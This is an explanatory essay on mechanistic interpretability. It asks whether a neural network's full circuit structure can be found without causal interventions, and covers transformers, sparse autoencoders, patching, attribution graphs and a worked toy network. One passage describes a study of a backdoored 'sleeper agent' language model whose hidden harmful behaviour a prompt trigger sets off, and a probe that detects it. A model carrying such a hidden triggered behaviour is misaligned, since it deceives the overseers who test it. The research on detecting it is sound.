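# Can the full circuit structure of a neural network be found without causal interventions?

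## Circuits in neural networks and how researchers find them today

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps. Training produces the steps by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the trained weights carry out. Much of their work is a search for circuits, which are parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym.

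Researchers define circuits on a graph of the network's computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a graph whose nodes are the network's operations and whose arrows carry each operation's result to the next, with no path that loops back. These results are the network's activations, which differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and some of the arrows between them, that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a node can be anything from an entire layer to a single learned feature, and the graph looks very different depending on the choice.

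### The parts of a transformer

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation,

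$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It also connects every block directly to every later block. GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers, has 192 blocks and therefore more than 18,000 of these connections, not counting any within blocks.

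An MLP block works on each token position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and determines what in the stream activates that neuron, and the matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds back.

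Attention blocks carry information between positions. Each block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes an attention pattern, a table of how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and uses it to copy a transformed version of the stream from earlier positions to later ones. Elhage and colleagues show that one pair of weight matrices determines which positions a head draws on, and a separate pair determines what it carries over from them.

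The best-known circuit in language models uses two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and, later, A B again. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the previous token. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to the position right after the first B, and raises the score of C as the next token. Because the later head needs the earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

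"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also introduced a way to read the connections between blocks from the weights. Because the residual stream is linear, multiplying the output weights of one block by the input weights of a later one gives the direct linear effect of the first on the second, called a virtual weight. However, many neurons share the stream. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and by the paper's estimate, the neurons below the halfway point of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

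### Features and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the nodes of a circuit because they are already part of the network. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active for several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore began to look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in a layer's activation space. Its strength tracks some concept, and it affects the network's behaviour in ways that involve that concept.

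The most influential explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but a thousand neurons form almost 500,000. The scheme works only when few features are active at once, because otherwise their patterns become hard to tell apart. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire has argued, in an essay quoted in thezvi's blog post *I Can See Everything*, that researchers misread the early evidence for it.

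If features do overlap, something has to pull them apart, and the usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

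Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second discourages large or numerous feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is then the direction of one feature, which a person or another language model can name by looking at the inputs on which the feature is strongest. Many of these features are easier to name than neurons. But the reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and its predictions became about as poor as those of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

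Sharkey and colleagues' second criticism is more relevant to circuits. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network but not the computation that produced them. Transcoders partly address this. Researchers train a transcoder to predict an MLP block's output from its input, again using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features can then replace the block's neurons as steps in the computation.

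### Probes, ablation and patching

After choosing some units, a researcher has to find out what they do. One standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present in the activations.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a "sleeper agent", a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They took prompts in which the model's turn was a yes or no answer to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the averages as a detector. The detector distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score of over 99%, where 50% is chance, although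 the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

Such a probe is excellent for detection but reveals almost nothing about the circuit. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of input produce activations so far apart that many different directions would separate them, so success with one direction does not establish that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues made the stronger, more general point that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Probes also do not identify the connections within a circuit. For example, finding the same information at layers 5 and 9 does not show that layer 9 got it from layer 5.

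To learn what a network uses, researchers interfere with it. They set some internal quantity to a value that the network did not compute, run the rest of the network, and see what changes. This is an intervention. The plainest kind is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching copies in the unit's activation from a run on a different input instead. Barez and colleagues give the effect of patching a set of components $S$, on an input $x$, as

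$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ is the activation from the other run, and $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the score of one answer. In words, it is the metric on the original run minus the metric on the patched run.

Cirillo and colleagues give an example using a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the first MLP block's output with the output from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, an effect of 0.002 − 7.753 = −7.751, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third MLP block alone also changed the answer.

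So each of those three blocks matters for distinguishing the two sounds, but the experiment doesn't show how they connect. Path patching tests a single arrow by replacing only what one component passes to another. Automatic circuit discovery, or ACDC, does this systematically. It works backwards from the output, patches one arrow at a time, deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold, and keeps the rest as the circuit. This requires a separate run of the network for every arrow. Edge attribution patching is an approximation that needs less computation. It uses gradients (the rate at which the metric changes with each activation) to estimate the effects of all the arrows from two forward runs and one backward pass.

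Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers first pick a task and a set of inputs that exercise it, then choose what will count as a node, and then use interventions to separate the relevant nodes and arrows from the rest. They then propose and test explanations of what each part does. Interventions can mislead in several ways, but even a flawless one would yield a result that describes only a single task that somebody thought to define. Sharkey and colleagues also cite work by Miller and colleagues which implies that a circuit can match the network well on average over a task but badly on individual examples.

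### Attribution graphs

A newer method maps the computation behind one answer to one prompt and doesn't require a task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call the result an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They began with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with these features to make a "replacement model". On its own, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded the easiest cases and those the original got wrong.

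That is too loose a match for studying the original, so they tightened it one prompt at a time. They added a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder had missed, and they held the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run. On that particular prompt the replacement then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. An arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the size

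$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for each feature's activity in full, with the corrections appearing as nodes of their own that have no explanation behind them.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then through features that promote the token "DAG". The full graphs are far too big to look at, with up to millions of arrows even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20%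 of the behaviour explained.

"National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. The method holds these fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs. Attribution graphs can also be built without transcoders, as in *ADAG* (2026), which uses MLP neurons as the nodes. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability work, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the original results.

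The arrows in an attribution graph are computed from weights and the activations of a single run, so drawing the graph does not require swapping activations in the original network one by one. But the replacement model could match the original's activations on a prompt and still work differently inside. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues used interventions, perturbing features and comparing the resulting changes with those the graph implied. The changes mostly agreed qualitatively with the graph, with some deviations.

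### From single circuits to the whole graph

Researchers run these experiments even though anyone who has a network's files can read every weight and record every activation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation graph as the full causal graph of how inputs become outputs. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. They inspected each weight and activation of their own network and could say what rules these encoded. Others later automated the extraction of rules, until networks grew so large that nobody could make sense of the results. According to Mueller and colleagues, the field then moved to visualisation and probes, and later to interventions, which began to take hold around 2017.

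Researchers already have a network's complete graph in its files, but the graph is enormous and its nodes may be the wrong ones for understanding the network. The graphs that people can read each cover one task or one prompt, and it is far from obvious that many of them could be combined into a single map of the network. It is an open question whether a method other than probes and interventions could produce that map in meaningful units. The lack of such a method so far is weak evidence that none is possible, since, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute the structure found in them.

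## What "full circuit topology" means

The topology of a graph is its pattern of connections: which nodes it has and which of them are joined by arrows. The full circuit topology of a neural network would be the complete pattern, covering all of the network's behaviours. But researchers draw several graphs of the same network, and the phrase could mean any of them. Ameisen and colleagues note that even "circuit" has many meanings in the literature. Some of these graphs can be read directly from the network's files, while others may have no unique form. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much they can differ.

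### A worked example

The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It has four hidden units and one output, $y$:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3),$$

$$r=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2-r+5h_3.$$

There are only four possible inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $r$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
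| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output always equals $x_1$. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy $x_1$, so their sum would be 2 when $x_1$ is 1, and $r$ subtracts the surplus. $h_3$ fires only if the inputs add up to more than 3, which never happens here, but its outgoing weight of 5 is the largest in the network.

### Five graphs of the same network

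The simplest graph is the architecture's wiring, which is the whole computation graph with no arrows left out. Suppose that in the example both inputs feed $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, that these three feed both $r$ and $y$, and that $r$ feeds $y$, for a total of 13 arrows. Developers know this graph before training starts, so finding it is trivial. A naive use of interventions would just reproduce it, because intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, as Bleher (2026) points out in *The Tangled Web They Weave*.

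Training gives each arrow a weight. In the example, three weights are zero (from $x_2$ to $h_1$, from $x_2$ to $h_2$, and from $h_3$ to $r$), so ten arrows remain. These arrows form the weighted graph between native units, the units the network already has, such as neurons. For a plain multi-layer perceptron, Ameisen and colleagues treat these weights as the global account of how neurons interact. In a transformer, the weights alone don't determine how strongly one position influences another, because the attention patterns change with the input.

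The weighted graph is easy to obtain, but researchers dispute whether it explains much. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. Attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers.

A graph of influence measured on one input, such as an attribution graph, leaves out whatever is inactive on that input. If we size the example's arrows the same way, as activation times weight, we get seven arrows into active units when $x_1=1$ and none when $x_1=0$. But an output of 0 is as much a result of the network's computation as an output of 1.

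Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. In this model, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but by default the graph only includes features that are on. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers can now draw single-input graphs routinely, but they still have to judge what to include.

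The most ambitious target is a global graph between learned units, and it is the one whose existence and recoverability are really in doubt. In the example, one could define a new unit $f=h_1+h_2-r$, meaning "$x_1$ is on", and draw a single path from $x_1$ through $f$ to $y$. Ameisen and colleagues say the field's North Star is "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They say their attribution graphs fall short of this because each is valid only locally. Their transcoders also have weights that are the same for every prompt, from which they hope to estimate a "connectome", but it would describe the replacement model, not the original. They also found most of the global connections hard to understand, partly because features that never fire together can still have large weights between them.

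Finally, "topology" can mean the structure of the algorithm the network carries out. Mueller and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean something close to a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. In the example, the algorithms "copy $x_1$" and "make two copies and output 1 if either is on" both match all four rows of the table, but only the second predicts what happens if $h_1$ fails.

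Real models raise the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers between 0 and 99, using all 10,000 sums, and found a web of heuristics. Some features place the answer in a rough range, while another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who began from how language models represent numbers, had described addition as a "Clock" algorithm, which works out the answer separately in several moduli (remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on) and combines the results. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method. If they are right, the two accounts describe much the same algorithm, but their graphs look quite different because they use different levels of detail, and there is no agreed level to use.

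### Possible, active and necessary edges

Much of the confusion comes from the word "edge", the usual term for an arrow in a graph. An edge is possible if the architecture allows one unit to feed another. It is active on a given input if it carries a nonzero amount into a unit that is itself active. It is necessary if cutting only that edge changes the output, where cutting means replacing what the edge carries with zero.

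The example has 13 possible edges. Seven are active when $x_1=1$, and five of those are necessary. Cutting the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while cutting the edge from $h_1$ to $r$ switches $r$ off and raises the output to 2. Cutting the matching edges from $h_2$ has the same effects, and cutting the edge from $r$ to $y$ also gives 2. But cutting the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ leaves the output at 1, because $h_2$ still produces a 1 and $r$ drops to 0. The same is true of the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$. The graph of necessary edges therefore contains no edge from either input, although the output is a copy of $x_1$.

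Methods that score whole units disagree just as much. In the table below, $h_2$ would have the same entries as $h_1$.

| Measurement | $h_1$ | $r$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the edge to $y$ | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Correlation with $y$ over the four inputs | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Total gradient of $y$ when $x_1=1$ | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Set the unit to 0 when $x_1=1$ | $y$ stays at 1 | $y$ rises to 2 | $y$ stays at 1 |
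| Copy in its value from a run with $x_1=1$ when $x_1=0$ | $y$ rises to 1 | $y$ falls to −1 | $y$ stays at 0 |

Ranking units by weight or by gradient puts $h_3$ first, although it does nothing. The gradient for $h_1$ is zero because its direct effect of +1 on $y$ cancels its effect of −1 through $r$. Zeroing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone also makes that unit look irrelevant, but zeroing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Because $h_1$, $h_2$, $r$ and $y$ are equal on every input, no statistic of these recordings, including correlation, can distinguish $h_1$ from $h_2$ or reveal that the network subtracts $r$.

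Researchers have known about the zero gradient for a long time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated it with a similar network, where either of two inputs could saturate the output. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value on a reference input and divides up the difference in output. If the reference is $x_1=0$, their basic rule for nonlinear units gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ half the credit each, because each contributes 1 directly and is assigned half of the 1 that $r$ subtracts. This is sensible, but it depends on which reference the researcher chooses.

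The last two rows of the table differ for $h_1$ because the direction of patching matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) explains this with logic gates. Putting corrupted activations into a normal run finds all the edges of an AND gate, where every input is needed, but misses edges of an OR gate, where any one input is enough. Putting normal activations into a corrupted run does the reverse. Either direction finds edges whose effects add up. In the example, $r$ is an AND of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network as a whole computes their OR.

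To see whether such gates occur in a real model, Chen and colleagues ran patching in both directions on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They sorted the edges into gates by which direction had found them, then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one edge made little difference at supposed OR gates, but did about as much damage as removing two at AND gates. These results support the idea that redundancy like that of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is real. A year earlier, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) had noted that nobody had shown simultaneous redundant causes in large language models, and had expected most causes to be additive. It is less clear how common OR gates are, because the proportions Chen and colleagues found varied a lot with the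 discovery method.

Mueller's paper also explains why chains of edges can mislead. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, when $x_1=1$, changing $h_1$ changes $r$, and changing $r$ changes $y$, but zeroing $h_1$ doesn't change $y$. An edge therefore describes only how one unit affects the next, and one can't assume that influence carries along a path.

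### What "full" demands

A full graph must have a stated set of nodes. If the nodes are learned features, they depend on the data used to find them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text did. A graph could include every feature from the general-text autoencoders and still have no node for refusal.

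A full topology must also include edges that matter only locally. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for succession (what comes next in a sequence) that had no incoming edges, because the method kept only nodes that affected the model's final output. When he made the feature's own activation the target instead, he found that features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. Keeping every local edge would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping only some of them, although a full topology in the strict sense would have to include them all.

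Recording effects between pairs of units may not be enough either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that circuit methods commonly give each edge a single score, which doesn't record whether the edge's effect depends on another edge. In the example, cutting the edge from $h_1$ to $r$ raises $y$ by 1, and so does cutting the edge from $h_2$ to $r$, but cutting both still raises it by only 1. Bleher therefore replaces the graph with a structure that can also record the joint effect of a group of neurons on another neuron. Testing every pair of separate groups among $N$ neurons would take on the order of $3^N$ tests. For 100 neurons that is more than $10^{47}$, far too many to run one by one. A full topology of a large network therefore has to leave out most joint effects or express them compactly.

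The range of inputs also matters. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ may also be 2, then $h_3$ fires when both are, and the output becomes 6. Three more edges become active, even though the weights are the same. Bleher found a similar dependence in a trained network with eight hidden neurons that sorts points into the four quadrants of a plane. The structures he built from the four quadrants had 24, 220, 132 and 38 elements. Untrained networks gave structures just as large, so their size is not evidence of learning.

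Chen and colleagues' work gives one reason why circuits for separate tasks might not combine into the full circuit. They show that the smallest circuit that best reproduces a network's output on a task needs only one edge from each OR gate. One could collect such circuits for every task and still miss backup edges if the same edge of each gate was chosen every time.

Anyone who claims to have found a network's topology therefore has to specify its units, its range of inputs and the definition of an edge. In the example, "the nonzero weights between the neurons" describes a graph with ten edges and "the edges that are individually necessary when $x_1=1$" describes one with five, but "the topology of the network" is not a precise description of a graph. More than one graph may fit even a precise definition, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on causal methods in interpretability,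 argues that counterfactual tests do not determine the edges.

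## What an intervention is, what it misses, and whether it can be avoided

An edge in a circuit represents the causal claim that changing one unit would change another. The usual argument that such claims require interventions comes from causal inference theory, which mostly concerns patients, economies and other systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect directly. A neural network's weights give researchers access to all of its workings, so it is not obvious that the argument applies to networks.

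### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the levels using a structural causal model. Such a model has background variables $U$, which come from outside the system, a probability distribution over them, and one equation for each variable inside the system:

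$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the other variables that feed directly into $V_i$. Running the equations as they stand produces the observational probabilities, such as $P(Y\mid X=x)$. To intervene on $X$, one replaces its equation with the constant $x$ and runs the rest, which gives $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$. A counterfactual takes one actual case, keeps its background variables, and asks what $Y$ would have been if $X$ had been different.

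The levels can lead to opposite conclusions. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only these patients develop high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe a drug that helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual level concerns individuals who have already had their outcome. Among those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment on patients could establish this figure, because nobody can go back and treat the same people differently.

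Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this gap between the levels is almost universal, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. For a structural causal model picked at random, the probability that information from a lower level would answer every question at a higher one is zero. Between observation and intervention, the gap has no exceptions. For any model in which some variables depend on others, one can build a second model that gives the observations exactly the same distribution, but in which every variable depends only on a single background variable. In the second model, intervening on one variable never affects another.

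In a neural network, the input can act as that background variable. A network in which each layer feeds the next produces the same recordings as a device that looks up every activation directly from the input, so no number of recordings can distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the same problem in finite, deterministic systems, so the fact that networks are deterministic doesn't remove it. Training a more powerful model on the recordings doesn't help either. Xia (2021) reports in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that even an arbitrarily expressive neural network can't predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

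However, the theorem assumes the researcher knows nothing else about the system. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not rule out causal inference from observations combined with assumptions, such as a partial causal diagram. For a network, knowing the architecture is enough to exclude the look-up device.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to research on language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request provides evidence only at the level of observation. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. That result still doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other circuits can pass the same test.

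Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for claims about raw activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else as it was. The difficulty is more serious for claims about concepts, because the researcher must know which change in the activations amounts to a change in "toxicity" and nothing else.

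### Do the weights already contain every causal fact?

There is an argument that interventions are unnecessary in principle. A network is a set of equations, all given by its weights and architecture. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant, and its result follows from the remaining equations and the input. Therefore no experiment on the network can add information that isn't already in the weights and architecture.

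The premises are well supported. Like Mueller and colleagues, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how language models compensate for damage, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) represent a network as a structural causal model, with its computation graph as the causal graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that the activations and output are deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. The weights are available to anyone who has the network's files, but not to someone who can only use the model over the internet.

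Bareinboim and colleagues accept the same conclusion for science in general, observing that if we know a system's mechanisms, we can "read off" any causal information by calculation or simulation. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore limits methods that rely only on recorded activity, but not methods that use the weights. The weights leave out only which inputs the network will receive, and a researcher has to specify those for an experiment too.

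The weights can contain information that is infeasible to extract. For instance, groups of neurons have too many joint effects to calculate one by one. Experiments have the same limit, because running a network on a computer with an altered activation is a way of calculating the result. Both approaches need shortcuts, and some exist. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, finds the separate effect of a tiny change in each activation, for all activations at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Whether good enough shortcuts exist for the whole topology is an empirical question that the argument from the weights cannot settle.

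Another objection is that "reading off" a causal fact by computing what an altered network would do is still an intervention. This is true of many methods that appear to work on weights, including those that use ablations as a training objective. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that removing a direction from a single component's output weights has the same effect on the rest of the network as removing it from the component's activations. In small transformers, the resulting output scores never differed by more than 0.000008. So editing weights and rerunning the model is also an intervention.

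But some causal facts follow from the equations without running an altered network. If the weight from one neuron to another is zero, the first has no direct effect on the second for any input. If a unit's output enters a sum, removing it changes the sum by exactly that output. The philosophical account behind interventionist methods allows for this, because it defines causal claims in terms of possible interventions, whether or not anyone carries them out. As Millière and Buckner describe it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if there is a *possible* intervention on $X$ that would change $Y$ while everything else stays the same.

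The most important objection for circuits is that the equations don't specify which variables to use. Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. The equations also leave open whether the units should be neurons or learned features. These points are true, but they apply equally to interventions, because a patching experiment can't begin until somebody has decided what to patch. The argument from the weights therefore survives, but it shows only that the causal facts are all there. It doesn't show that a procedure exists for finding the right units or for summarising the facts in a graph that a person could use.

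### How far a method departs from the network's own run

Methods differ a great deal in how far the values they use depart from those in the network's original run. The table orders the main ones roughly by the size of that departure.

| Method | Values used beyond the original run | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | None | None |
| Information flow routes | None | None |
| Varying the input | Activations from other inputs | One run per input |
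| Attribution patching | Gradients, and activations from one other input | One forward and one backward pass |
| Contextual decomposition | Partial activations | About one modified pass per source |
| Activation patching | Mixtures of two runs | One run per unit or edge |

Information flow routes use the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At each point, the method compares every term $z_j$ with the total $y$ and gives it a share of the credit in proportion to

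$$\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|y-z_j\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. It starts at the output, keeps the terms with large shares, and repeats the process on the components that produced them. This is fast and involves no intervention. However, a large share only means that a term makes up much of the total, not that the behaviour would change without it. Terms that push against the total also vanish. If the total is 1 and the terms are 1, 1 and −1, the last one gets a score of zero, although removing it would double the total.

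Varying the input intervenes on the input but not on anything inside the network, so every activation is one the network can really produce. Bleher based a form of ablation on this. To suppress a group of neurons, he gradually changes the input to lower their activations, then tests whether another neuron has changed significantly. On small networks, the edges he found agreed with those from three standard circuit-discovery methods wherever his method and the standard one could represent the same edge.

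The weakness of the approach shows up in a network that Bleher built by hand, whose computation he knew exactly. The clearest edges joined two first-layer neurons to the second-layer neuron they feed, but these edges ran in both directions, although signals in that network only travel forward. Changing the input changes causes and effects together, so one needs to know the architecture to tell which is which.

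Attribution patching estimates the result of a patch from gradients. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on the original input, $\tilde a$ its activation on another input, and $M$ the measure of the output. By a first-order Taylor expansion, the effect of patching is

$$M(a)-M(\tilde a)\;\approx\;(a-\tilde a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient on the right is the limit of smaller and smaller interventions, but it is computed with the chain rule, without running an altered network. By a strict definition it is not an intervention, although it estimates the effect of one. The estimate's accuracy depends on the network being nearly linear between $a$ and $\tilde a$. Suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$. If a patch raises $a$ from 0 to 3, the unit goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages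 the gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. This catches some of the effects that a single gradient misses, but requires more passes.

Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen source and a remainder $\gamma$. Linear layers can process the two parts separately, but a nonlinear function $\sigma$ cannot, so the method needs a rule for dividing its output. One such rule assigns to the source

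$$\beta'=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta)+\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big],$$

which is the average of what $\beta$ adds on its own and what it adds on top of $\gamma$. The network computed $\sigma(\beta+\gamma)$ but never $\sigma(\gamma)$, which is what the neuron would have produced without the source. The method thus swaps one large intervention for many small hypothetical ones, and its answer depends on the dividing rule. A purely passive method exists, then, but the methods that better capture what would happen otherwise all evaluate the equations somewhere the network did not go.

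### Values the network never produces

A full intervention, such as setting a neuron to zero, can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about normal operation. Copying in an activation from a real run gives that unit a realistic value, but the combination of that value with the rest of the network's activations may still be impossible. Bleher's input-moving ablations avoid such states, but they cannot change a cause while leaving everything else alone.

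Patching a direction instead of a whole unit can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(u,w)$, where $u$ is −1 or +1 depending on the answer but has no effect on later layers, and $w$ can affect the output but is 0 on every input. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, from a run at $(1,0)$ into a run at $(-1,0)$, gives $(0,1)$. The output changes because $w$ is now 1, so the diagonal looks like the place where the network stores the answer, even though $u$ doesn't affect the output and $w$ never varies without the patch. Khemais notes that illusions of this kind can pass the usual checks of sufficiency and necessity.

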